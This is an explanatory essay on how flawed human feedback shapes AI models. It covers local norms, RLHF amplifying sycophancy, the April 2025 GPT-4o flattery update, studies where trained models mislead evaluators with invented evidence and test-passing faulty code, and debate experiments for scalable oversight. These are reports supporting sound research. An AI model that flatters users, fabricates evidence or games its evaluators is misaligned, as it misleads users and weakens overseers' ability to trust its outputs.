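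In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) recruited 19 people from five African communities: Hausa in Nigeria, Kikuyu and Luo in Kenya, AmaXhosa in South Africa and Xichangana in Mozambique. AI models wrote and illustrated 199 short stories about everyday life with diabetes. The participants scored stories about their own community from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted its way of life, and marked the words and parts of pictures that influenced their scores.

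A story could mention the right food and still seem wrong because a character cooked it the wrong way, ate it on the wrong occasion or addressed an elder too casually. The participants also disagreed about some stories. Ochieng and colleagues brought them together to discuss these cases and let them keep or revise their views, which revealed expectations that community members disagree about.

Five AI models then scored the same stories with the same instructions. Their scores closely tracked those of the Luo participants, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.89, and tracked those of the Hausa participants fairly well. For AmaXhosa stories, no model's scores correlated with the participants' scores at a statistically significant level. For Xichangana stories, the models' scores were 35 to 45 points higher than the participants'. A developer who had tested the AI judges only on Luo stories would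 have had good reason to trust them, despite their large errors on Xichangana stories.

The study had about four people per community, too few to establish what Luo or Hausa people in general think. But it shows that a check in one community is weak evidence about another, even when both are on the same continent and judge stories on the same subject.

### Is the mistake the rater's?

Irving and Askell count local correctness among the reasons why a person may be unable to give the right answer, but it isn't obvious that the person is at fault. Suppose people in a town called Ashby think a trustee who receives $30 should return $15. A developer can end up with the wrong answer for Ashby in several ways:

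| What happens | What is at fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer asks what a trustee should return but doesn't mention Ashby | The question | Name the community |
| The developer asks what most trustees in Ashby return | The question | Ask what they should return |
| Someone from another town guesses | The choice of rater, and her lack of knowledge | Ask residents, or tell her what they said |
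| A resident misjudges what her neighbours think | Her lack of knowledge | Ask many residents for their own views in private |

The first two mistakes would remain even if the rater were perfectly rational and well informed. The other two are cases of ignorance, like a layperson's ignorance of blood clots. Local correctness therefore adds a new kind of fact for people to be ignorant of, rather than a new human weakness. It also means that the developer may have asked the wrong question.

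This kind of fact is unusual because it depends on what people think. A doctor can be right about blood clots even if everyone else in town disagrees with her, but nobody can be right that Ashby expects $15 if its residents don't expect it. Experts on Ashby have to learn the answer from its residents, and the answer can change when residents change their minds.

Ashby's norm may not settle what a trustee there ought to do. Some local norms do almost completely decide what people should do. Drivers in Britain should keep left because the other drivers do, and there is no deeper reason to prefer the left. The trust game is less clear. If investors in Ashby send $10 because they count on getting $15 back, a trustee who returns $5 lets them down, which is a reason to return more in Ashby than elsewhere. But someone could believe that trustees everywhere should divide the money equally. On her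 view, a survey of Ashby would show how much people there demand, but not how much they should get. Irving and Askell say only that correctness *may* be local, and no experiment that measures how much trustees return can show whether it is.

### Who belongs to the community?

A developer who follows local norms still has to decide whose opinions count. Berg and colleagues' first players were students at the University of Minnesota, so their community could be the university, the state, the country or people of their age. Johnson and Mislin found that students return less than other people, so students surveyed about how much a trustee should return might also give a lower figure than their parents would.

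Even a clearly defined community can contain people with opposite interests. Irving and Askell would ask "a group of participants in a previous game", but they don't say whether these should be investors, trustees or both. In Riyadh, the researchers asked men whether women should be allowed to work. This made sense for their purpose, because husbands usually made the final decision. But a model trained on the answers would have learned a norm about women's lives from men alone.

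Online communities have a similar problem because the replies they accept reflect the values of those most able or willing to take part, as Gerard and Volkova point out. If moderators have driven out everyone who disagrees with them, the remaining conversations will show a strong consensus. Ochieng and colleagues chose their participants more deliberately, requiring them to have learned the community's language and way of life through their own experience. Still, all 19 were between 18 and 44, and older people might have disagreed with them about how a young character should speak to an elder.

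Smaller communities make it easier to represent such differences, but there is less evidence about each community. Lin and Wei propose communities as a compromise between giving everybody the same model and giving each person their own. The six-country results suggest that nations are often too large, since people in the same country differ so much. The results on small subreddits suggest that current models perform poorly for groups with little data online.

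### What if the norm is unjust?

Suppose a careful survey finds that people in Ashby openly agree that a trustee should return $15 to investors of the trustee's own ethnic group but nothing to anyone else. According to Irving and Askell's fourth reason, this could be the correct answer for Ashby. But their first reason lists favouritism towards one's own group as a bias that makes answers wrong. A prejudice shared by everyone in a town could therefore count as both the correct answer there and a bias.

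Irving and Askell define human values as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection, with differences between groups of people taken into account". If reflection comes first, Ashby's residents might give up their rule about outsiders after thinking it over with full information, in which case the survey recorded only an uncorrected opinion. This is probably the best reading, since Irving and Askell define the right answer as the idealised one throughout. But it means that a survey alone can never show that a local answer is correct. Somebody also has to judge which local differences would remain after reflection, and outsiders making that judgment are likely to favour their own customs.

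One reply to worries about unjust norms is that identifying a norm doesn't mean endorsing it. An anthropologist can report that a village forbids women to own land without approving of the rule. Gerard and Volkova defend their method this way. They say a community's acceptance of a reply is evidence of how its norms work in practice, not moral approval or consent.

The reply works for a model that only describes norms. If a user asks what people in Ashby expect of a trustee, the model should tell her about the rule against outsiders, because leaving it out would mislead her. She can then decide what to do. But Gerard and Volkova also train models to write replies that a community would accept, and such a model follows the norm instead of reporting it. Members of a support group for eating disorders might, for instance, come to tolerate tips for hiding weight loss from a doctor. A model trained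 on their conversations could learn to offer such tips, whatever its developers think of them. Gerard and Volkova recognise this kind of risk and say that deploying the method requires careful oversight.

A developer could separate the two tasks by training a model to predict what each community thinks, and deciding separately which norms the model should follow. For tipping or forms of address, the decision is easy, because following local custom does no harm and ignoring it gives offence. For Ashby's rule about outsiders, the developer has to make her own value judgement, because a survey would only show what people in Ashby think.

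## What do flawed answers do to a model trained on them?

Collecting more answers averages out raters' random errors but not their systematic ones. Training can amplify a systematic error, so that the model makes the same mistake far more often than the raters did.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet studied groups that decide by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every judge has the same probability $p$ of being right, and that the judges err independently, so that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. For an odd number of judges $n$, the probability that the majority is right is

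$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ judges are right, and the sum covers every case in which those $k$ judges form a majority. With 25 judges, $k$ runs from 13 to 25.

| Number of judges | Majority is right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
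| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

According to the theorem, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows if $p$ is above one half, and 0% if $p$ is below it.

Raters rarely make mistakes independently, because they have similar prejudices, read the same misleading wording or lack the same medical knowledge. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are ordinary, and each rater gets these right 70% of the time. The other 20 are misleading, perhaps because the worse reply sounds more confident, and each rater gets these right only 20% of the time. Each rater is then right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 25 raters gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 79% of the time, and a majority of a million raters would be right only 80% of the time.

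Checking how strongly the judges agree wouldn't help the developer find the errors. Typically, 17 or 18 of the 25 judges agree on the right answer to an ordinary question, while about 20 agree on the wrong answer to a misleading one. If she kept only the labels with the most agreement, she would throw away good labels and keep bad ones.

### How training enlarges a small lean

AI researchers call a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't "sycophancy". Suppose a man shows a chatbot his business plan, and raters compare two equally accurate and useful replies, one of which also calls the plan brilliant. If 60% of raters prefer the flattering reply, it gets a score advantage of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, the same advantage that the confident but worse reply had in the first section. Adding more raters would make the estimate of this advantage more precise but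 wouldn't remove it.

The developer then trains the language model to get high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what this training would produce if it worked perfectly. If the original model gives reply $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, and the reply's score is $r(y)$, the trained model gives it with probability

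$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

$\beta$ measures how heavily training weights the score relative to the penalty. For the two replies about the business plan, the formula multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{0.41\beta}$, or $1.5^\beta$.

| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Flattery, if the model began at 50% | Flattery, if the model began at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
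| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 5 | 88% | 46% |
| 10 | 98% | 86% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

The model ends up flattering nearly everybody, although 40% of raters preferred the plain reply. Because most raters preferred flattery, flattering everyone wins approval most often. In the same way, a gambler who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time wins most often by betting on heads every time, rather than on 60% of the flips.

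Real replies also differ in accuracy, clarity and much else. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases flattery on a question only when flattering replies are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. This condition can fail even if raters prefer flattery in most comparisons. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the flattering reply in nine pairs out of ten, but 95% prefer the honest reply in the tenth. In log-odds, flattery leads by 0.2 in each of the nine pairs and honesty leads by 2.9 in the tenth, so honesty scores higher on average and weak training would reduce flattery.

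Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

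The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of replies increased, flattery became more common on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and less common on the others. Selecting from more replies therefore amplifies the reward model's good preferences as well as its bad ones.

### Do raters really prefer flattery?

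An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of replies by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Raters modestly preferred replies that matched the user's beliefs. This feature was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

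Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the flattering reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the truthful reply less reliably when the misconception was harder. When people don't know the answer themselves, their ignorance and the flattery both make them more likely to choose the false reply.

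In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three collections of human comparisons. An AI grader rated how strongly each reply agreed with the user.

| Collection | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less | Share agreeing more, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers playing the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
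| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The 59% is close to the 60% in the business-plan example, but much of this agreement was deserved because the user was right. People's preferences when the user is wrong are a better test. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable reply 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF the difference was only 3 points, and in Community Alignment people preferred the less agreeable reply 2 points more often.

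One possible explanation is that people are easier to flatter about their own opinions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who judge replies to their own questions will reward agreement more than independent raters do. The Chatbot Arena figure fits their conjecture, but the collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how a bias grows during training when the scores come from an AI judge rather than from these human comparisons. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward flattery. For each value, they trained one copy of a small language model under a judge told to emphasise it and another under a judge told to favour its opposite. After 10 training steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than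 the others. The gap was 1.7 points after 500 steps and 3 points after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%.

This supports the claim that training increases a bias, but the effect is far smaller than in the business plan table. Ordinary training may stop long before it reaches the theoretical limit, and other parts of the score may count against flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

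On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often identifies a real fault, but users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

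OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and its other tests before release didn't catch the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive results from users.

This is strong evidence that relying on people's approval can lead a developer to miss a fault. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Flattery also has causes outside training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training.

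### What flattery does to users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did when responding to similar requests for advice. If people approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60. The models did this even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

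In one case reported by the technology news site The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's "commendable" intention to clean up and blamed the park.

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. After a single conversation with a flattering model, people were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship. The experiments measured people's intentions, so they don't show how many later failed to apologise.

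A 2025 preprint of the paper reports that participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would therefore reward the behaviour that had made the participants' judgement worse.

### Can models learn to fool their raters?

People can usually recognise praise, even if they like it, but a mistake in a long argument or a computer program is harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes such mistakes more convincing.

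In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, computing and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers knew the correct answers and compared people's judgements before and after the models' RLHF training.

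| Task and source of the reward | Change in how often people approved | Wrong outputs people approved, before | Wrong outputs people approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were rarely more correct than before, but people accepted wrong outputs about 60% more often in both tasks. Wen and colleagues report these increases as "24.1%" and "18.3%", which are percentage points.

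The trained models learned to support wrong answers with invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the original models' outputs, so their carelessness doesn't explain the change.

However, the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the passage questions were never given the passage, so they could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it. The model being trained was given a passage cut so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, it didn't contain enough information to answer the question. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

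Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chatbot preferences. They used a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full passages, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions, and they don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading people.

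The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It is better evidence that when neither the model nor its judge can work out the right answer, the model can still earn a higher score by becoming more persuasive, and real people may then believe it.

### Where the remaining mistakes collect

Geoffrey Irving, who proposed studying such problems with Askell in 2019, later helped develop a more general argument at the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when developers train AI systems to win human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

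Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in a batch of reports. Fifty are arithmetic slips, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 are doubtful assumptions, which they catch 10% of the time. If training removes each kind of mistake in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 5 slips and 45 doubtful assumptions remain. The reports now contain half as many mistakes, but reviewers catch only about 9 of the remaining 50, or 18%, down from 50% before training. Reviewers who counted only the mistakes they caught would think the number of mistakes had fallen by 82%.

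The reports improve in this example, but they could get worse if training also taught the system new ways to look right, as may have happened with the programs that passed evaluators' simple tests.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss AI systems that research how to make later AI systems safe. Their argument applies to tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which include many value questions. They also warn against counting evidence twice. Ten research papers may all suggest that a new system is safe, but they can all be wrong if they share one mistaken assumption. Condorcet's judges have the same problem when they misread the same question.

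They make this case by argument, not experiment, and they acknowledge that many mistakes by current systems are still fairly easy to catch. They also point out that scientists usually discover hidden mistakes eventually, when later experiments fail. The danger is greatest when a mistake can do serious harm before anyone can correct it.

### When wrong labels do little harm

Neural networks can learn well from very bad data. In 2017, David Rolnick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. It still identified more than 90% of new digits correctly.

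A network can learn from mostly random labels because the correct label is still the most common one. With ten digits to choose from, 100 random labels for pictures of a 3 include about ten of each digit, and adding one correct label makes about eleven 3s. Given enough pictures, the network can detect this small difference.

The result would have been different if the wrong labels had followed a pattern. If most people labelled every 7 with a bar through it as a 4, the network would learn to classify those digits as 4s.

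Random errors in comparisons between replies can do just as little harm. If 70% of raters choose the better reply and the rest err for unrelated reasons, the better reply scores about 0.85 higher. A model that began by giving the better reply half the time would then give it about 99% of the time under the formula for perfect training with $\beta = 5$, making it more reliable than the raters.

Even if most of a developer's labels are excellent, her model could still go wrong on questions where most raters share a prejudice or lack the same knowledge. Correct labels about which of two summaries is clearer don't necessarily make up for wrong labels about medicine.

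She can also limit the damage by training less strongly. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found that people liked a model's summaries more as it was trained harder to raise its score from a reward model, but only up to a point, after which they liked them less. That drop in approval showed the researchers that the reward model had stopped tracking what people wanted. There may be no such drop when a model learns to flatter, because people can keep approving of flattery, as the users who tested the GPT-4o update did.

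## Do people judge better with arguments, research or more time?

Training a model less strongly on raters' answers limits the damage from bad ones. A developer can also try to get better answers by showing raters arguments, letting them look things up or giving them more time. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests replacing the question "Do you prefer A or B?" with "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?"

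The 4,000 drivers might all vote for a link road that would slow them down. If somebody first told them that everyone else would use the link too, and that the narrow roads would fill up, many of them could work out that their journeys would get longer without having to think of the argument themselves.

But someone has to choose the argument, and the wrong one can make people's answers worse. For example, a road builder could truthfully tell each driver that she would save 25 minutes today if she were the only one using the link.

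### How debate works

Irving and Askell propose finding good arguments through debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The developer trains both systems to win, much as AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. This training will make a debater honest only if honesty is the best way to win. Irving and Askell hope it is, because an opponent can expose a lie.

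Their example is an assistant that helps a woman choose a holiday. One system, Red, proposes Alaska, and the other, Blue, proposes Bali. She doesn't know enough about the two places to decide. Red says her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which seems to settle the matter, but Blue replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Red has no answer, so Bali wins.

Red could have objected instead that Bali is far too hot. Blue would have replied that she prefers too hot to too cold. If Red then said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, Blue would point out that it is January, and Red would lose again.

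The woman reads only one of these exchanges, but if Red is good at debating, it will have picked the objection most likely to succeed. If that objection fails, she can infer that the others would have failed too. This inference is unreliable if the debaters can't predict which arguments will win, because they will then overlook important ones and the woman won't know.

She can check the facts about the passport and the month. She can also ask herself whether she prefers heat to cold, as Blue claims. But if she constructs her preference on the spot, her answer is less reliable than it seems, because Blue's remark may itself make her think of cold weather.

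In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them had to lie about it. They could draw rectangles to show the judge where an ear or a nose was, but she saw nothing of the photograph except one pixel that each player could reveal at the end. The honest player usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller areas until one pixel exposed the lie.

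In a debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson who had followed it from the start believed the liar, because she had misunderstood the question and the honest expert never noticed. In the next debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the liar.

### Better for good judges, worse for bad ones?

Irving and Askell conjecture that debate amplifies the abilities a judge already has, so it would help judges above some level of ability and harm those below it. For example, a judge who gives up a prejudice when someone points it out would make better decisions with debate than alone, while a judge who enjoys hearing her prejudice confirmed would reward debaters for confirming it.

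Training could greatly amplify a judge's tendency to favor honest or dishonest debaters, just as it could turn a 60% preference for flattery into a model that flatters nearly everybody. If a judge sides with the honest debater in 60% of debates, enough training should make debaters tell the truth nearly always, but if she does so in only 40%, training should produce skilled liars. The relevant figure is her success rate against the best liar that training can produce, not against an average one.

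Irving and Askell call the threshold only an intuition. They warn that many judges might fall between clear success and clear failure, and that the threshold might differ from question to question. Someone who judges a debate about bus timetables well could still judge one about immigration poorly.

### Experiments with human judges

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with 19 people, most of them from New York University's debating team. The judge had to choose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about a science-fiction story that she hadn't read. Two debaters who had read it each defended one answer. On each turn, a debater could show her up to 250 characters of quotation from the story. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters.

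After every round, the judge stated how likely she thought each answer was and decided whether to continue. If she continued $t$ times and finally gave the right answer a probability of $p$, her score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05t$$

The best possible score is 0. A judge who puts 80% on the right answer and stops at once scores −0.32. She should continue if one more round would take her to 90%, because her score would rise to −0.20, but not if it would take her only to 82%, because the penalty for the extra round would outweigh the gain.

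Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to one expert who defends the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation. In 52% of the consultancies that they got wrong, the consultant had hidden the relevant evidence. More skilful experts should overlook less as debaters and hide more as consultants, so Michael and colleagues expect debate's advantage to grow. But when they used GPT-4 in place of the human experts, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suspect GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving. They also introduced consultancy about four months after the debates began, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

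*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used AI systems of varying strength as the experts. Stronger consultants won judges' agreement more often, which made the judges less accurate, according to a summary in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). With two debaters, however, stronger debaters led to more accurate judgements, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026). Supporters of debate would hope for this result, since AI systems are getting better at arguing. A larger 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues covered many more tasks, but its judges were weak AI models, so it isn't direct evidence about people.

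*FindTheFlaws* also points out that most of these tests check whether the judge reached the right verdict, but not whether she found the real flaw in the losing argument. A judge who rejects a false argument because it is badly written gets full credit, though she would probably accept a well-written false argument.

### When the AI is usually right

A judge who believed everything the consultants told her would have been right half the time. People use AI systems because the systems are right much more often than that. If a system is right on about 75% of a set of questions, a judge can match it by always agreeing, so help is useful only if it gets her above 75%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) applied this stricter test in *Confirmation Bias*, the conference version of the 2025 paper.

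In a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people talking to an AI model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that people did well partly by cross-examining the model. But a re-examination of the study found that, in 399 attempts at questions of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none.

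Recchia and colleagues think many participants may have simply answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose a woman knows 30 answers out of 100, and the model gets 70% of any group of questions right. She gets 30 right by herself and 49 of the other 70 by copying, for a total of 79, without judging any arguments. If the model also got all 30 of her questions right, she would score no higher than the model alone.

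The message counts are weak evidence by themselves, because people may have sent more messages when the question was harder. The rule also can't explain all of Bowman's result. People working with the model also did better on questions about long stories, which they had no time to read in full, and on those questions the number of messages made no difference.

The team then ran a preliminary experiment with 192 people, who each answered four two-option questions. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each participant guessed, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and answered again. Half of them also read a model-written argument for each option before the discussion.

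| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 75% |
| People who could question the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both sides | 73% |

People were right about 55% of the time before talking to the model, so the conversation helped. But those who saw no arguments did significantly worse than if they had copied the model's answers. The group that read arguments for both sides was right close to 75% of the time, though its improvement over its first guesses wasn't significantly larger than the other group's.

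The researchers arranged for the model's own answer to be wrong on one of each participant's four questions. Participants correctly overruled the model in 72 of the 192 cases in which it was wrong. Since they were right 71% of the time overall, they must also have rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers, so they introduced more errors than they corrected.

The arguments for both sides helped most when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who had read them were more accurate than people who hadn't. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. They also looked at 72 cases in which people had overruled the model. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people had caught it contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from several replies. A system that lied consistently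 would give people fewer such chances.

### Does looking things up help?

Participants in the preliminary experiment couldn't consult anything except the model and spent about seven minutes on each question. For the main study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The topics were much the same, with surgery as the medical one. For each question, participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read an answer by GPT-4, and estimated again. They knew these answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities. GPT-4 also gave half of the participants a list of points to look into.

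GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. People who received its research advice ended up right 73% of the time and those who didn't 74%, an insignificant difference. The advice made answers slightly worse among the first 67 participants and made no difference among the remaining 39, who had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for each right answer. Specialists who examined the advice on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

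Research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several participants wrote that they had become surer the AI was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Confirmation bias is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

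That reasoning has some merit. Suppose a woman is 75% sure that the AI's answer is right, and her research finds contrary evidence for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. She should become about 80% sure if she finds none, and drop to about 33% if she finds some. So a careful researcher will often become surer of a wrong answer. But her average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall, in this case to about 66%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which supports the claim that they were biased. Some of the rise might still have been justified if they had trusted GPT-4 too little at the start, or if its 12 wrong answers were unusually hard to disprove.

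Research had some value, since people moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. Ten other people, who did the same research without seeing AI answers, were right 73% of the time on average. Their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people in the main study. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, and two scored only 50% and 58%. If these ten were typical, seeing the AI's answer pulled nearly everyone towards 75% accuracy, which helped the weakest researchers and held back the best. But the group was small and not randomly assigned, so its results can't establish this.

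The models in both experiments are several generations old. A current model would probably get more of these questions right, so a judge would find it even harder to do better than copying the model's answers, and would have fewer errors to practise on.

### Advice without feedback

People could learn when to trust an AI system if they found out afterwards whether it had been right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each participant discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

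| | Always-right assistant persuaded people | Always-wrong assistant persuaded people |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% of the time | 21% of the time |
| People received no feedback | 38% of the time | 48% of the time |

Without feedback, people believed the always-wrong assistant at least as much as the always-right one, even though they could question the assistant for up to five minutes each time. Arguing for the truth was an advantage only when participants already felt very confident in their own answer.

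A rater who judges value questions is like the people in the second row, because nobody can tell her afterward which of her judgments about white lies or kidney patients were correct.

### How persuasive are AI systems?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied opinions about policy, which are much closer to value questions. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who could prepare in advance and earn large bonuses.

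The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI's methods and seeing what it would have written in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results. An AI system also raised more money than professional fundraisers when each person could give away any part of a £1 bonus, increasing the average donation to a children's charity by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

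AI systems seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they wrote more. When the researchers made them reply as slowly and briefly as people do, they made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of a persuader's claims were false, people were hardly more likely to suspect them of making things up (a correlation of 0.05).

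When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This doesn't help a developer much, because a rater gives her verdict straight after reading the argument, when the effect hasn't yet faded.

These persuaders had no opponent, so the experiments are closer to consultancy than to debate. An honest debater could have pointed out the false claims. But a debater with time to answer only five claims would leave most of 37 unanswered, so the rules of a debate should probably limit how many each side can make. In 2019, Irving and Askell asked the more general question of whether restricting what debaters can say would make debates easier to judge.

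The experiments also can't show whether people's judgement got better or worse. Someone who hears several good reasons for a policy she has never thought about may be right to change her mind. To say that the AI misled her, the researchers would need to know what she should have thought.

### What a test with known answers leaves out

Nearly all the other experiments avoided this problem by using factual questions. Irving and Askell recommended this because an experimenter who doesn't know the true answer can't tell whether debate led to it. They wanted researchers to start with simple questions and work up to value-laden ones.

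Even if debate helps people judge factual questions, it may not help them judge value questions. A debater who defends a false answer about a story has to hide or deny something in the story, and her opponent can quote it. But two debaters who disagree about the concentrated and the spread-out bus plans may agree on every fact, including how many riders and residents each plan would serve. Then there is no lie to expose, and the judge may choose the debater who describes the lonely pensioner or the crowded platform more vividly.

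Debate could still help with the factual part of the question, for example by exposing an inflated ridership forecast. The experiments are reasonable evidence about that part, though they suggest that a layperson gains little from debate when the AI already knows more than she does.

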